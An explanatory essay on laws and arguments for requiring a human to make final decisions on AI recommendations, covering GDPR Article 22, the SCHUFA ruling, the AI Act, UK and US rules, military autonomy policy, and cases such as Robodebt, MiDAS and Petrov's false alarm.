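# Requiring a human to make the final decision on AI recommendations: the case for it and its cost in error and speed

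## What it means to require a human decision

Many laws and company policies let an AI system recommend an outcome but require a person to decide it. Such rules exist in lending, hiring, welfare, medicine and war, and people disagree about how much good they do. For example, a man applies to a bank to borrow £8,000. Software compares his income, debts and repayment history with those of past borrowers, estimates the chance that he will default, and recommends refusal. A loan officer has to open the file and sign before the bank can send the man a decision letter.

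When the software recommends rejecting a loan, the officer's choice is the final decision, the one that takes effect. If she approves the loan anyway, that is an override. It corrects a mistake if the applicant would have repaid, and makes one if he would have defaulted. Two rates describe her work over many applications. Her catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that she replaces with the right answer, and her wrong-override rate is the share of right recommendations that she replaces with a wrong answer. An officer who accepts every recommendation scores zero on both, and one who reverses every recommendation scores 100% on both, so neither rate means much alone. The bank will also struggle to measure them, because it can't observe whether an applicant who was denied a loan would have repaid it.

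### Before the decision, during it, or afterwards

The loan officer is a human in the loop, meaning that no decision takes effect until a person has made or approved it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how American law treats such people, defines the term as a person involved in one particular algorithmic decision. A human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene, but does not approve each decision. For example, a bank might let its software refuse applications all day while a supervisor watches a screen and can halt it if refusals suddenly jump. A safety driver in a self-driving car has much the same role, and a rule that such a car must carry a person able to take over is called a driver mandate. With no human in or on the loop, the software refuses the loan and sends the letter. Banks can also mix these arrangements through review by exception,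 in which an officer reviews only the files that a rule picks out, such as those where the software's confidence score is low.

These labels hide differences in how much the person can change the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes these differences using computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute. It treats the human as an "oracle", an outside source that a machine may consult, and examines how the consultation can affect the result. Under "trivial monitoring", the person can stop the machine but cannot otherwise alter its answer. In an "endpoint action", the machine does its work and hands over once, and the person's answer becomes the result. In an "involved interaction", the two pass work back and forth with no fixed limit.

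A loan officer could work in any of these three ways. If she can only sign the refusal or leave it unsigned, she is monitoring. If she can grant the loan instead, she performs an endpoint action, which is roughly what people mean by a human making the final decision. If she can correct the applicant's income, rerun the software, question a debt it has counted twice and rerun it again, the interaction is involved. Chiodo and colleagues expect the most from involved interaction because the person has more chances to notice a problem before it affects the result. They accept that it also makes the computation harder to predict.

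The arrangements also differ in when a person reviews the case. The officer reviews it before the refusal takes effect, but the bank could instead let the software refuse at once and offer the man an appeal. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, distinguishes the two in draft guidance of March 2026. In the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ADM is automated decision-making), "human involvement" means a person's part in reaching the decision, while "human intervention" means a review that the affected person can request after an automated decision has been made. The organisation must act on the request within a month, or within three months if the case is complex.

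If applicants can appeal, the bank officer spends time only on the files that people contest. But an applicant who is refused a loan must learn that he can appeal, decide to do it, and go without the loan in the meantime.

Terminology varies between regulators. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, uses "intervention" for overriding or suspending a system during its operation. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities, uses "review" for the appeal and "oversight" for the whole process. Anyone reading these words in a policy has to check which stage its drafters meant.

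### Four conditions for a real review

A signature is little proof that the officer read the file closely, so regulators have tried to state what a review must contain. Their lists differ in wording and length, but Palmer (2026), a cyber security specialist who opposes routine human review, finds in the essay *The red flag for AI?* that they converge on four elements: timing, authority, competence and independence from the AI's output.

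On timing, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* requires the person to act before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still be changed. Helping to design the software does not count, because that happens before anyone knows of the applicant. Occasional spot checks do not count either, because the unchecked files have had no human involvement. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) takes a similar position on timing, but says that where decisions are too fast or too numerous for anyone to examine each one, organisations should consider other means, such as analysing samples.

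Authority means that the reviewer can change the outcome in practice as well as on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal power to change a category, but *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above. A reviewer who expects trouble each time she disagrees with the software also lacks authority in practice, even if her job description grants it.

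To be competent, the loan officer needs to understand lending and know where the software tends to go wrong. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests training on known failures and periodic tests of how well people decide without the system's help. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. It therefore becomes harder to find an officer competent to correct the software as it gets better at judging loans.

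Independence from the output means that the reviewer weighs the evidence herself instead of treating the recommendation as the evidence. This is the hardest condition to verify from outside. When the ICO looked at automated recruitment tools, most employers said that their managers made the decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a typical case in which a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. A manager trained to review every score reads the green files but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping, or approval without real examination of the case. It classes those rejections as solely automated even though a human clicked the button, so only the successful candidates in that hiring round had a human decision.

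Some lists add to these four. The EDPS adopts one from Sarah Sterz and colleagues that includes "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer must want to prevent harm. Time could also be added, since even an officer with full authority and long experience will rubber-stamp recommendations if she has forty seconds a file. The Global Privacy Assembly asks for a reasonable workload, and the EDPS checklist includes a maximum quota per shift.

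### Two ways for a reviewer to fail

Even a reviewer who meets every condition can err in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people also discount information that contradicts the output. This bias produces errors of commission, where the officer follows a bad recommendation, and errors of omission, where she misses a problem because the software did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than their own judgment. The psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in 2015, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists among its causes an inflated view of one's own ability and distrust left over from past errors.

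Automation bias gets more attention than aversion, especially from people who write rules for military AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) argue in *What is Human in Judgment?* that aversion can do as much damage. Their example is Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the American warship USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

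A reviewer needs to tell good recommendations from bad ones and act on the difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that researchers call this appropriate reliance. Her overall rate of agreement is almost no guide to this ability, since she could accept nine recommendations in ten and reject only good ones. Kahn and colleagues come close to sorting people into the trusting and the suspicious when they reason that strong automation bias must go with low aversion. That is plausible as a claim about someone's average leaning, but the same reviewer can accept a bad recommendation and reject a good one an hour later.

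Simple compromise can cause both failures. Suppose the officer always settles halfway between her own estimate and the software's. This gives the software too much weight when she has information it lacks, such as that the applicant's employer closed last week, and too little when it has detected a pattern in the repayment history that she cannot see. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) summarises research by Balakrishnan and colleagues, which found that people make this kind of error, relying too much on the algorithm where their own insight is worth more and too little where it is worth less.

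Experience can also move one person from trust to distrust. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. After a long run of good recommendations, the officer stops checking them. When she then sees a few bad ones, her trust can fall. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models her responsiveness to the next recommendation as *b* − *f*(*e*), where *b* is her starting level, *e* is the share of past cases in which she saw the algorithm err, and *f* grows with *e*. This is an assumption about behaviour, not a measurement, but it shows how an officer could become less willing to follow any later recommendation, including good ones.

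The decision-maker's existing beliefs also affect her decision. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people who answered questions with advice from two AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped, and bad advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases they had first got right. They kept a wrong answer more often when one of the systems gave the same answer, and they dropped correct answers more than 10% of the time when both systems gave the same wrong one.

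### Three questions in one dispute

People arguing about the loan officer tend to confuse three separate questions. One is whether she makes the decisions more accurate, and the answer depends on the comparison. Human augmentation means that the officer with the software does better than the officer alone. Human–AI synergy means that the two together do better than either does alone. Suppose that out of 100 files she would judge 70 correctly on her own, the software 85, and the two together 80. The software has improved her work, but the bank would make fewer mistakes if it used the software alone.

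Human review also takes time. At ten minutes a file, 300 files take one officer 50 hours, or more than six full working days. Whether the delay matters depends on the decision. A loan applicant can often wait a few days, but a bank that suspects a thief is emptying an account needs to freeze it immediately. Delay can even be the purpose of requiring a human decision, and Crootof and colleagues include "friction" among the roles that a human in the loop may play.

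The bank may also owe the applicant a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. Crootof and colleagues distinguish the human's corrective roles, such as catching errors and bias, from justificatory, dignitary and accountability roles, which concern the reasons for a decision, respect for the person it affects, and who answers for it. Someone who thinks a person should refuse an applicant face to face will not change her mind on learning that the software is right more often. Her view also leaves open when the human must be involved. A prompt appeal might give the applicant a hearing, but it would come too late to prevent a mistaken refusal.

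People take three main positions on this requirement. Supporters say that having a human make the final decision catches mistakes, ensures that someone is accountable and gives the affected person a hearing. One group of critics says the requirement adds errors and delay. Some of them, including Palmer, compare it to a red-flag law, a Victorian rule that made a person walk ahead of a self-propelled road vehicle. Other critics, including Ben Green and M. C. Elish, whose work Chiodo and colleagues summarise, say human review reassures people without protecting them, because it lends legitimacy to flawed systems and leaves the reviewer to take the blame when those systems fail.

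## Laws that require a human to decide

Laws on automated decisions usually restrict what a machine may decide alone or require that a person be able to step in, and the loan officer's signature serves a different purpose under each type. Few laws require a person to make every decision. The rule with the widest reach is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018.

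### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), read this as a ban, although the wording suggests a right that someone has to claim. A company can therefore break the rule even if no one has invoked it. The court also identified three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and its effects must be legal or similarly significant.

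The GDPR does not define "solely". In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities interpreted it to include decisions that a person merely rubber-stamps, so Article 22 still applies when a loan officer signs every refusal without reading it. If she does examine the file, Article 22 no longer applies, and the applicant loses its safeguards, including the right to have a person review the decision.

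Legal effects are changes to someone's rights or status, such as the loss of a welfare benefit that the law grants. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. The first is almost exactly the case of the bank customer whose loan the software recommends refusing.

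The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions to the ban. A company may fully automate a decision with the person's express consent, when a contract makes it necessary, or when EU or national law authorises it. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the company must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards, and the CJEU held that these include the same three rights. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

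In the excepted cases, a human is involved only on appeal. How strictly "necessary" is read in the contract exception matters a great deal to banks, because a person could make almost any loan decision that software can, but more slowly.

### When a credit score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders scores estimating how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret, citing business confidentiality. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

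The CJEU rejected that view, under which SCHUFA would have been outside Article 22 and only the lender could fall under it. It held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and that the calculation was clearly automated. To assess the score's effects, it relied on the German court's finding that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score is already a decision, and the ban applies to the agency that produced it.

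The judges also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap. OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything, and the lender could not have given her one, because it generally does not know how the agency builds its scores. Having a person make the final decision would have let the step that settled the outcome go unexplained.

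The ruling makes it harder to satisfy the law by adding a signature after a score. But it sets no threshold for "strongly", and how often lenders follow a score doesn't reliably show whether a person decided. An officer who reads every file and agrees with a very accurate score 98 times in 100 produces the same statistics as a colleague who reads none. The reasoning also relied on the involvement of three parties. A bank that builds its own scoring software can explain the score itself, so the gap is smaller, and the dispute is again about whether the officer's review is real.

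Under the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position can still produce credit scores if one of the three exceptions applies. The German court that referred the case doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

### An amendment that has not passed

The EU has not amended Article 22, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's data laws. It would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when companies may make them. The European digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this abandoned the model of a prohibition with limited exceptions.

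Member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, accepted much of the proposal's substance but objected to its form. In April 2026, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) described a compromise that kept the prohibition and its exemptions. Under a draft from May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a company could use the contract exception even if a human could also have made the decision. A bank, for example, would no longer have to argue that its loan officers could not do the work. A company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one.

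Both texts predate the negotiating position that the governments settled on 21 October 2026 and the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions can start only once the European Parliament has its own position. That may take a while, because Parliament paused its negotiations after a dispute inside its largest political group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 article from Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation.

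### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems themselves as well as the organisations using them. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists hiring, credit scoring, medicine, education and public administration among the fields concerned. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the oversight measures should suit the system's risks, degree of autonomy and setting.

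The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay alert to automation bias. They must also have the power to leave the system unused, to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

These are all abilities, and Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each output. The preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, leaves overseers to judge "if, when and how to intervene". A human on the loop is therefore enough for Article 14. A bank would still have to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR separately, so a design can comply with one law and violate the other.

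The same article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. The user may not act on a match unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, in activeMind.legal's wording. Both people need competence, training and authority. They may come from different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. This rule does require a human in the loop, and because it sits alongside the general duty, it is hard to read that duty as requiring the same thing.

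However, the two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This is a large exception because police and border forces are among the most likely users of these systems. Legislators could therefore remove the check where a false match would do the most harm.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems used in areas such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force six days before that and moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published* gives a start date of 2 August 2028. This amendment is separate from the stalled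 data package, which is also called an "omnibus".

Regulators will also have to work out how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An experiment is needed to find out whether a tired supervisor would press the stop button in time, since a checklist can only establish that the button exists. The Global Privacy Assembly's 2025 resolution on human oversight gives data protection authorities some common criteria, but it is not binding.

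### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 later replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*. The new articles took effect in February 2026.

British law allows fully automated decisions for most data, whereas EU law bans them with listed exceptions. A British bank no longer needs consent, a contract or a special law before it lets software refuse a loan by itself. It needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, with one narrow exclusion, and it must tell the applicant about the decision, let them make representations, provide a human review if they want one, and allow them to contest the result. For sensitive data, full automation still requires explicit consent or a legal justification that includes substantial public interest.

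Parliament relaxed the rule on when a human must take part in a decision, but tightened the definition of taking part. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involved "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The bank's cheapest lawful option may be to drop the officer's token sign-off and have the officer handle appeals instead. The applicant, who knows least about how the software works, would then be the first person to check the decision.

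### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Legislators have written rules requiring a human to decide one industry at a time, and the strictest rules apply to health insurance.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers utilization review, in which an insurer checks whether a treatment is medically necessary before paying for it. Software may assist, but it may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, can decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The prohibition does not mention approvals. The clinician's role is to catch wrongful denials, and legislators were less concerned about insurers paying for unnecessary treatment.

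Other states followed with wording that differs in ways an insurer's lawyers will notice:

- Nebraska does not allow AI to be the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary.
- Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make such a denial even partly.
- In Arizona, under a law that took effect in mid-2026, a medical director must review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

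A physician who reads the software's recommendation and then agrees with it would seem to comply with Nebraska's law. In Texas, the insurer might have to show that the recommendation played no part in the decision. Arizona's law comes closest to requiring that the decision be independent of the software's output.

A large share of patients fall outside these state laws. Many big employers pay their workers' medical bills directly instead of buying insurance, and a 1974 federal law largely keeps states from regulating such plans. Medicare, the federal programme for older people, has its own rules. Private insurers that run Medicare plans must have a physician or other suitable professional review any denial based on medical grounds before issuing it. In January 2026 the government also began a trial in six states in which contractors use AI to screen certain treatments under traditional Medicare.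 Licensed clinicians make any final decision to refuse.

The best-known employment bills failed. In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Where the system was the main basis for the decision, a human reviewer would have had to gather other evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it was too broad and burdened even innocuous tools. A bill in Congress, the No Robot Bosses Act of 2023, would have barred employers from relying exclusively on automated systems in employment decisions, but it died in committee.

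California's privacy regulator has issued partly similar rules, which took effect in January 2026. They give people rights to notice, to information and in many cases to opt out when a business uses automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, dismissal and lending. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid them by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. As in Europe, this exemption gives businesses a reason to claim that a human makes the decision.

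The main US federal policy, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (M-25-21), binds only federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review for people who want to appeal, but a person does not have to approve each decision. Senior officials can grant waivers. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not repeal any of those laws.

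### Weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not require a human to approve every strike, though people often read it that way. Under the January 2023 version, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems "will be designed to allow commanders and operators" to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it explains how the military can get such a weapon approved.

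The American government explained the phrase in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It called "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of human judgement suits every situation. A commander may exercise that judgement beforehand, by choosing the weapon, the area and the circumstances in which to switch it on. For example, if a ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles, a missile might arrive before a sailor could approve each shot, so the crew decide when to activate the gun and then supervise it.

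The directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. It exempts some categories from this approval, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks. It also calls for rigorous testing. These requirements cover the weapon and the conditions of its use, so a system could meet all of them and still select its own targets.

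In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It chose a looser phrase for the 2023 directive.

| Rule | Decisions covered | When the human acts | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Before the decision; under an exception, afterwards on request | A real review by someone able to change the result, or a valid exception with safeguards |
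| AI Act Article 14 (EU, from December 2027 or August 2028) | Uses of high-risk AI systems | During use, if the overseer sees a need | A system that trained people can understand, override and stop |
| AI Act two-person check (EU, from December 2027) | Actions based on a remote biometric match | Before any action | Separate confirmation by two competent people, unless the exception applies |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, section 80 (UK) | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Usually afterwards, on request | Notice, a chance to respond, human review and a way to contest |
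| SB 1120 (California) | Health-insurance denials, delays or changes on medical grounds | Before the decision | A determination by a licensed, competent clinician |
| Memorandum M-25-21 (US agencies) | High-impact government uses of AI | During use, and on appeal where appropriate | Suitable oversight and access to human review, or a waiver |
| Directive 3000.09 (US military) | Design and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | At design, approval and activation; not necessarily at each strike | Testing, senior review where required, and room for "appropriate" judgement |

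## The case for requiring a human to decide

Legislators who require a human decision seldom explain what they expect it to achieve. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that policymakers invoke human rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that human oversight protects them. Lawyers, philosophers and AI researchers have made the case more fully. Only some of their arguments depend on the person sometimes being a better judge than the machine.

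### Facts the system was never given

Software can use only the information that someone has given it. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts, from a professor's habits, that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are so rare. A loan officer might likewise know that an applicant missed a payment because his bank's website failed that week.

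Supporters think such cases are common in public services. Judges, police officers and social workers have to treat people alike but also respond to circumstances that rule-makers did not foresee. Even Green, a critic of oversight rules, accepts the Oxford researcher Reuben Binns's point that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context.

In Australia's aged-care system, an assessor meets the older person and enters the details into a program, which calculates the support package. The assessor cannot override the result, according to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026). If she notices something important that the form doesn't cover, she has no way to act on it.

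One reply is to improve the form so that it records the missing facts. Another is that people see too many exceptions. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed decades of research in 1989 and concluded that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula were wrong more often than right when they did. Crootof and colleagues also warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to supply whatever the machine lacks and forget that the combination has weaknesses of its own. The argument from missing facts is therefore strongest where important information regularly reaches the officer but not the software, and where someone checks that her overrides are mostly right.

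### One fault, thousands of people

A careless loan officer harms only the applicants she handles, but a software fault can harm everyone whose case the software processes, in the same way, before anyone notices. Supporters' main example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments.

Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings that people on benefits declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. Each year it used to pick about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches for compliance officers to investigate. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay information. The department could claim a debt only after these steps. This history comes from a Royal Commission's 2023 report, quoted at length in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*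 (2023).

In 2015 the government approved a cheaper method. Software found the mismatch and sent a letter telling the person to explain it online. If the person did not reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and lived on benefits until June. Averaging records her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so she seems to have hidden earnings the whole time she was on benefits. She owed nothing, because Australian law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income.

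The department had removed people from almost every step where they might have noticed this. Officers no longer checked the file or asked employers for records before the software raised a debt. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to force people online. Recipients had to document earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so officials could have predicted that most debts would be calculated by averaging. By late January 2017 the online system had raised such debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through it. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in this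 phase.

*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that the Robodebt scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, and a further settlement in 2025 cost A$548.5 million. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

An officer working in the old way would probably have caught most of the false debts, because employers' pay records would have shown when the person worked, but an officer instructed to average the income would have approved them. Something similar happened in 2015, when the department ran a manual version of the scheme and its staff also relied on the tax data to raise debts when people did not respond.

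Requiring a human to decide might have helped more by slowing the scheme down. The department planned to examine 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 files a year. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week. If an officer had had to decide every case, the department would have had to go back to picking the most suspicious ones, and far fewer people would have received a demand.

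Tribunal members struck down income averaging in many individual cases, but Robodebt continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention the problem. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, blames people's poor judgement about what the machine could do rather than the machine itself. Robodebt used a fixed arithmetical rule, not AI, so it is evidence about automation in general.

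In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun summed up the message of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) as "There should have been a human in the loop". The commission called for a clear route to review, publication of the rules and algorithms, and a body to audit automated decisions, but it did not go so far as to recommend that a person approve every decision. It also wanted officials to tell senior staff about significant tribunal rulings.

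Michigan had made a similar mistake two years before Robodebt began. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, and cut roughly a third of its staff around the same time. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' records, and sometimes spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly across the quarter, including weeks when the person had earned nothing. When it found a discrepancy, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. Someone who missed the ten-day deadline could receive a fraud finding that no employee had examined. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

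The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years and reversed about 44,000 of them. Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018) reports that 85% of the 40,195 findings MiDAS made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which an employee had some part. Employees may have prevented many false accusations, but the agency did not assign cases to them at random, so their cases may have differed from those MiDAS handled alone. Either way, almost 10,000 of the findings in which employees took part were false.

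An officer who reads one file at a time may also miss a fault that would be obvious to someone comparing a thousand files. The danger of repeated error is a good reason to have people examine a system's results together, but a weaker reason to have someone sign each one.

### Someone who can be moved by reasons

A person affected by a serious decision may want more than the correct result. If the man who applied for £8,000 missed three payments while his wife was in hospital, he may want to tell someone who understands what that means and could change their mind because of it.

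Courts and legislatures recognised this interest long before AI. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials had to offer people a hearing before ending their welfare payments. The Court found that written statements were not enough, partly because someone speaking in person can adapt their argument to what seems to matter to the decision-maker. In 1978 France barred its courts from basing any judgment of a person's conduct on automated processing that profiled their character, a forerunner of Article 22 of the GDPR.

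Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to judgment themselves. A judge who sentences a thief knows that she could one day stand trial. Software can't be in that position, however accurate its sentences are. But the roles are often reversible only in theory, since a well-paid official may never need the benefit she refuses to someone else.

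In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers justifications based on accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, individual treatment, and harm to third parties, and concludes that none of them supports a general right to a human decision. Human officials also generalise, and they often give thin reasons or none. Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, under which people could go to court to hold the system to standards of accuracy, fairness and privacy.

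The two rights are compatible. Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng, whose work Carney cites, draw on Huq's idea and also discuss human oversight of adverse decisions. Huq argues persuasively that a human decision-maker does not guarantee a hearing, since an officer can read a file without hearing from the person it concerns. But a well-calibrated system could still refuse the loan applicant without anyone listening to him. The Supreme Court also limited its own position in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the cost of more procedure, and let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing.

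Surveys suggest that the public wants a person to make the final decision. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 11,000 American adults and found that 71% opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, while 7% supported it. Fewer, 41%, opposed using AI to review applications, so many respondents distinguished between a recommendation and a decision. Few people had used a chatbot at the time, and opinions may have shifted since. In a Pew report of April 2025, 55% of American adults wanted more control over the use of AI in their own lives, but this could mean a right to opt out or appeal just as easily as a requirement that a human decide.

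Experiments suggest some reasons for this preference. In 2018 Min Kyung Lee found that people thought an algorithm was as fair as a manager at scheduling shifts, but less fair at hiring and judging performance. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia compared human and AI judges in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). Participants rated the AI proceedings as less fair, but the gap narrowed when the AI offered a hearing and gave decisions people could interpret. The gap seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubt that a machine could understand the litigant. Some of the public's preference for a human may therefore fade if people come to trust the machine's answers.

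### A pause before an irreversible act

Supporters of the requirement argue that a person should have time to doubt the machine when a mistake cannot be undone, as with a nuclear missile launch. A bank that wrongly refuses a customer, by contrast, can reverse the decision and pay compensation.

The best-known example given by supporters of the requirement is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty at a warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. The satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He had learned to expect a first strike with hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he distrusted the satellite system because it was new. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm.

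Pausing before acting on an alarm is worthwhile when *p* × *c* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, where *p* is the chance that the alarm is false, *c* is the chance that a pause exposes a false alarm, *L* is the loss from acting on a false alarm, and *D* is the expected loss from delaying or wrongly dismissing a true one. With nuclear weapons, *L* is so large that even a small chance of catching a false alarm can justify waiting. When a ship has only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, *D* is also large, so a pause may not be worthwhile.

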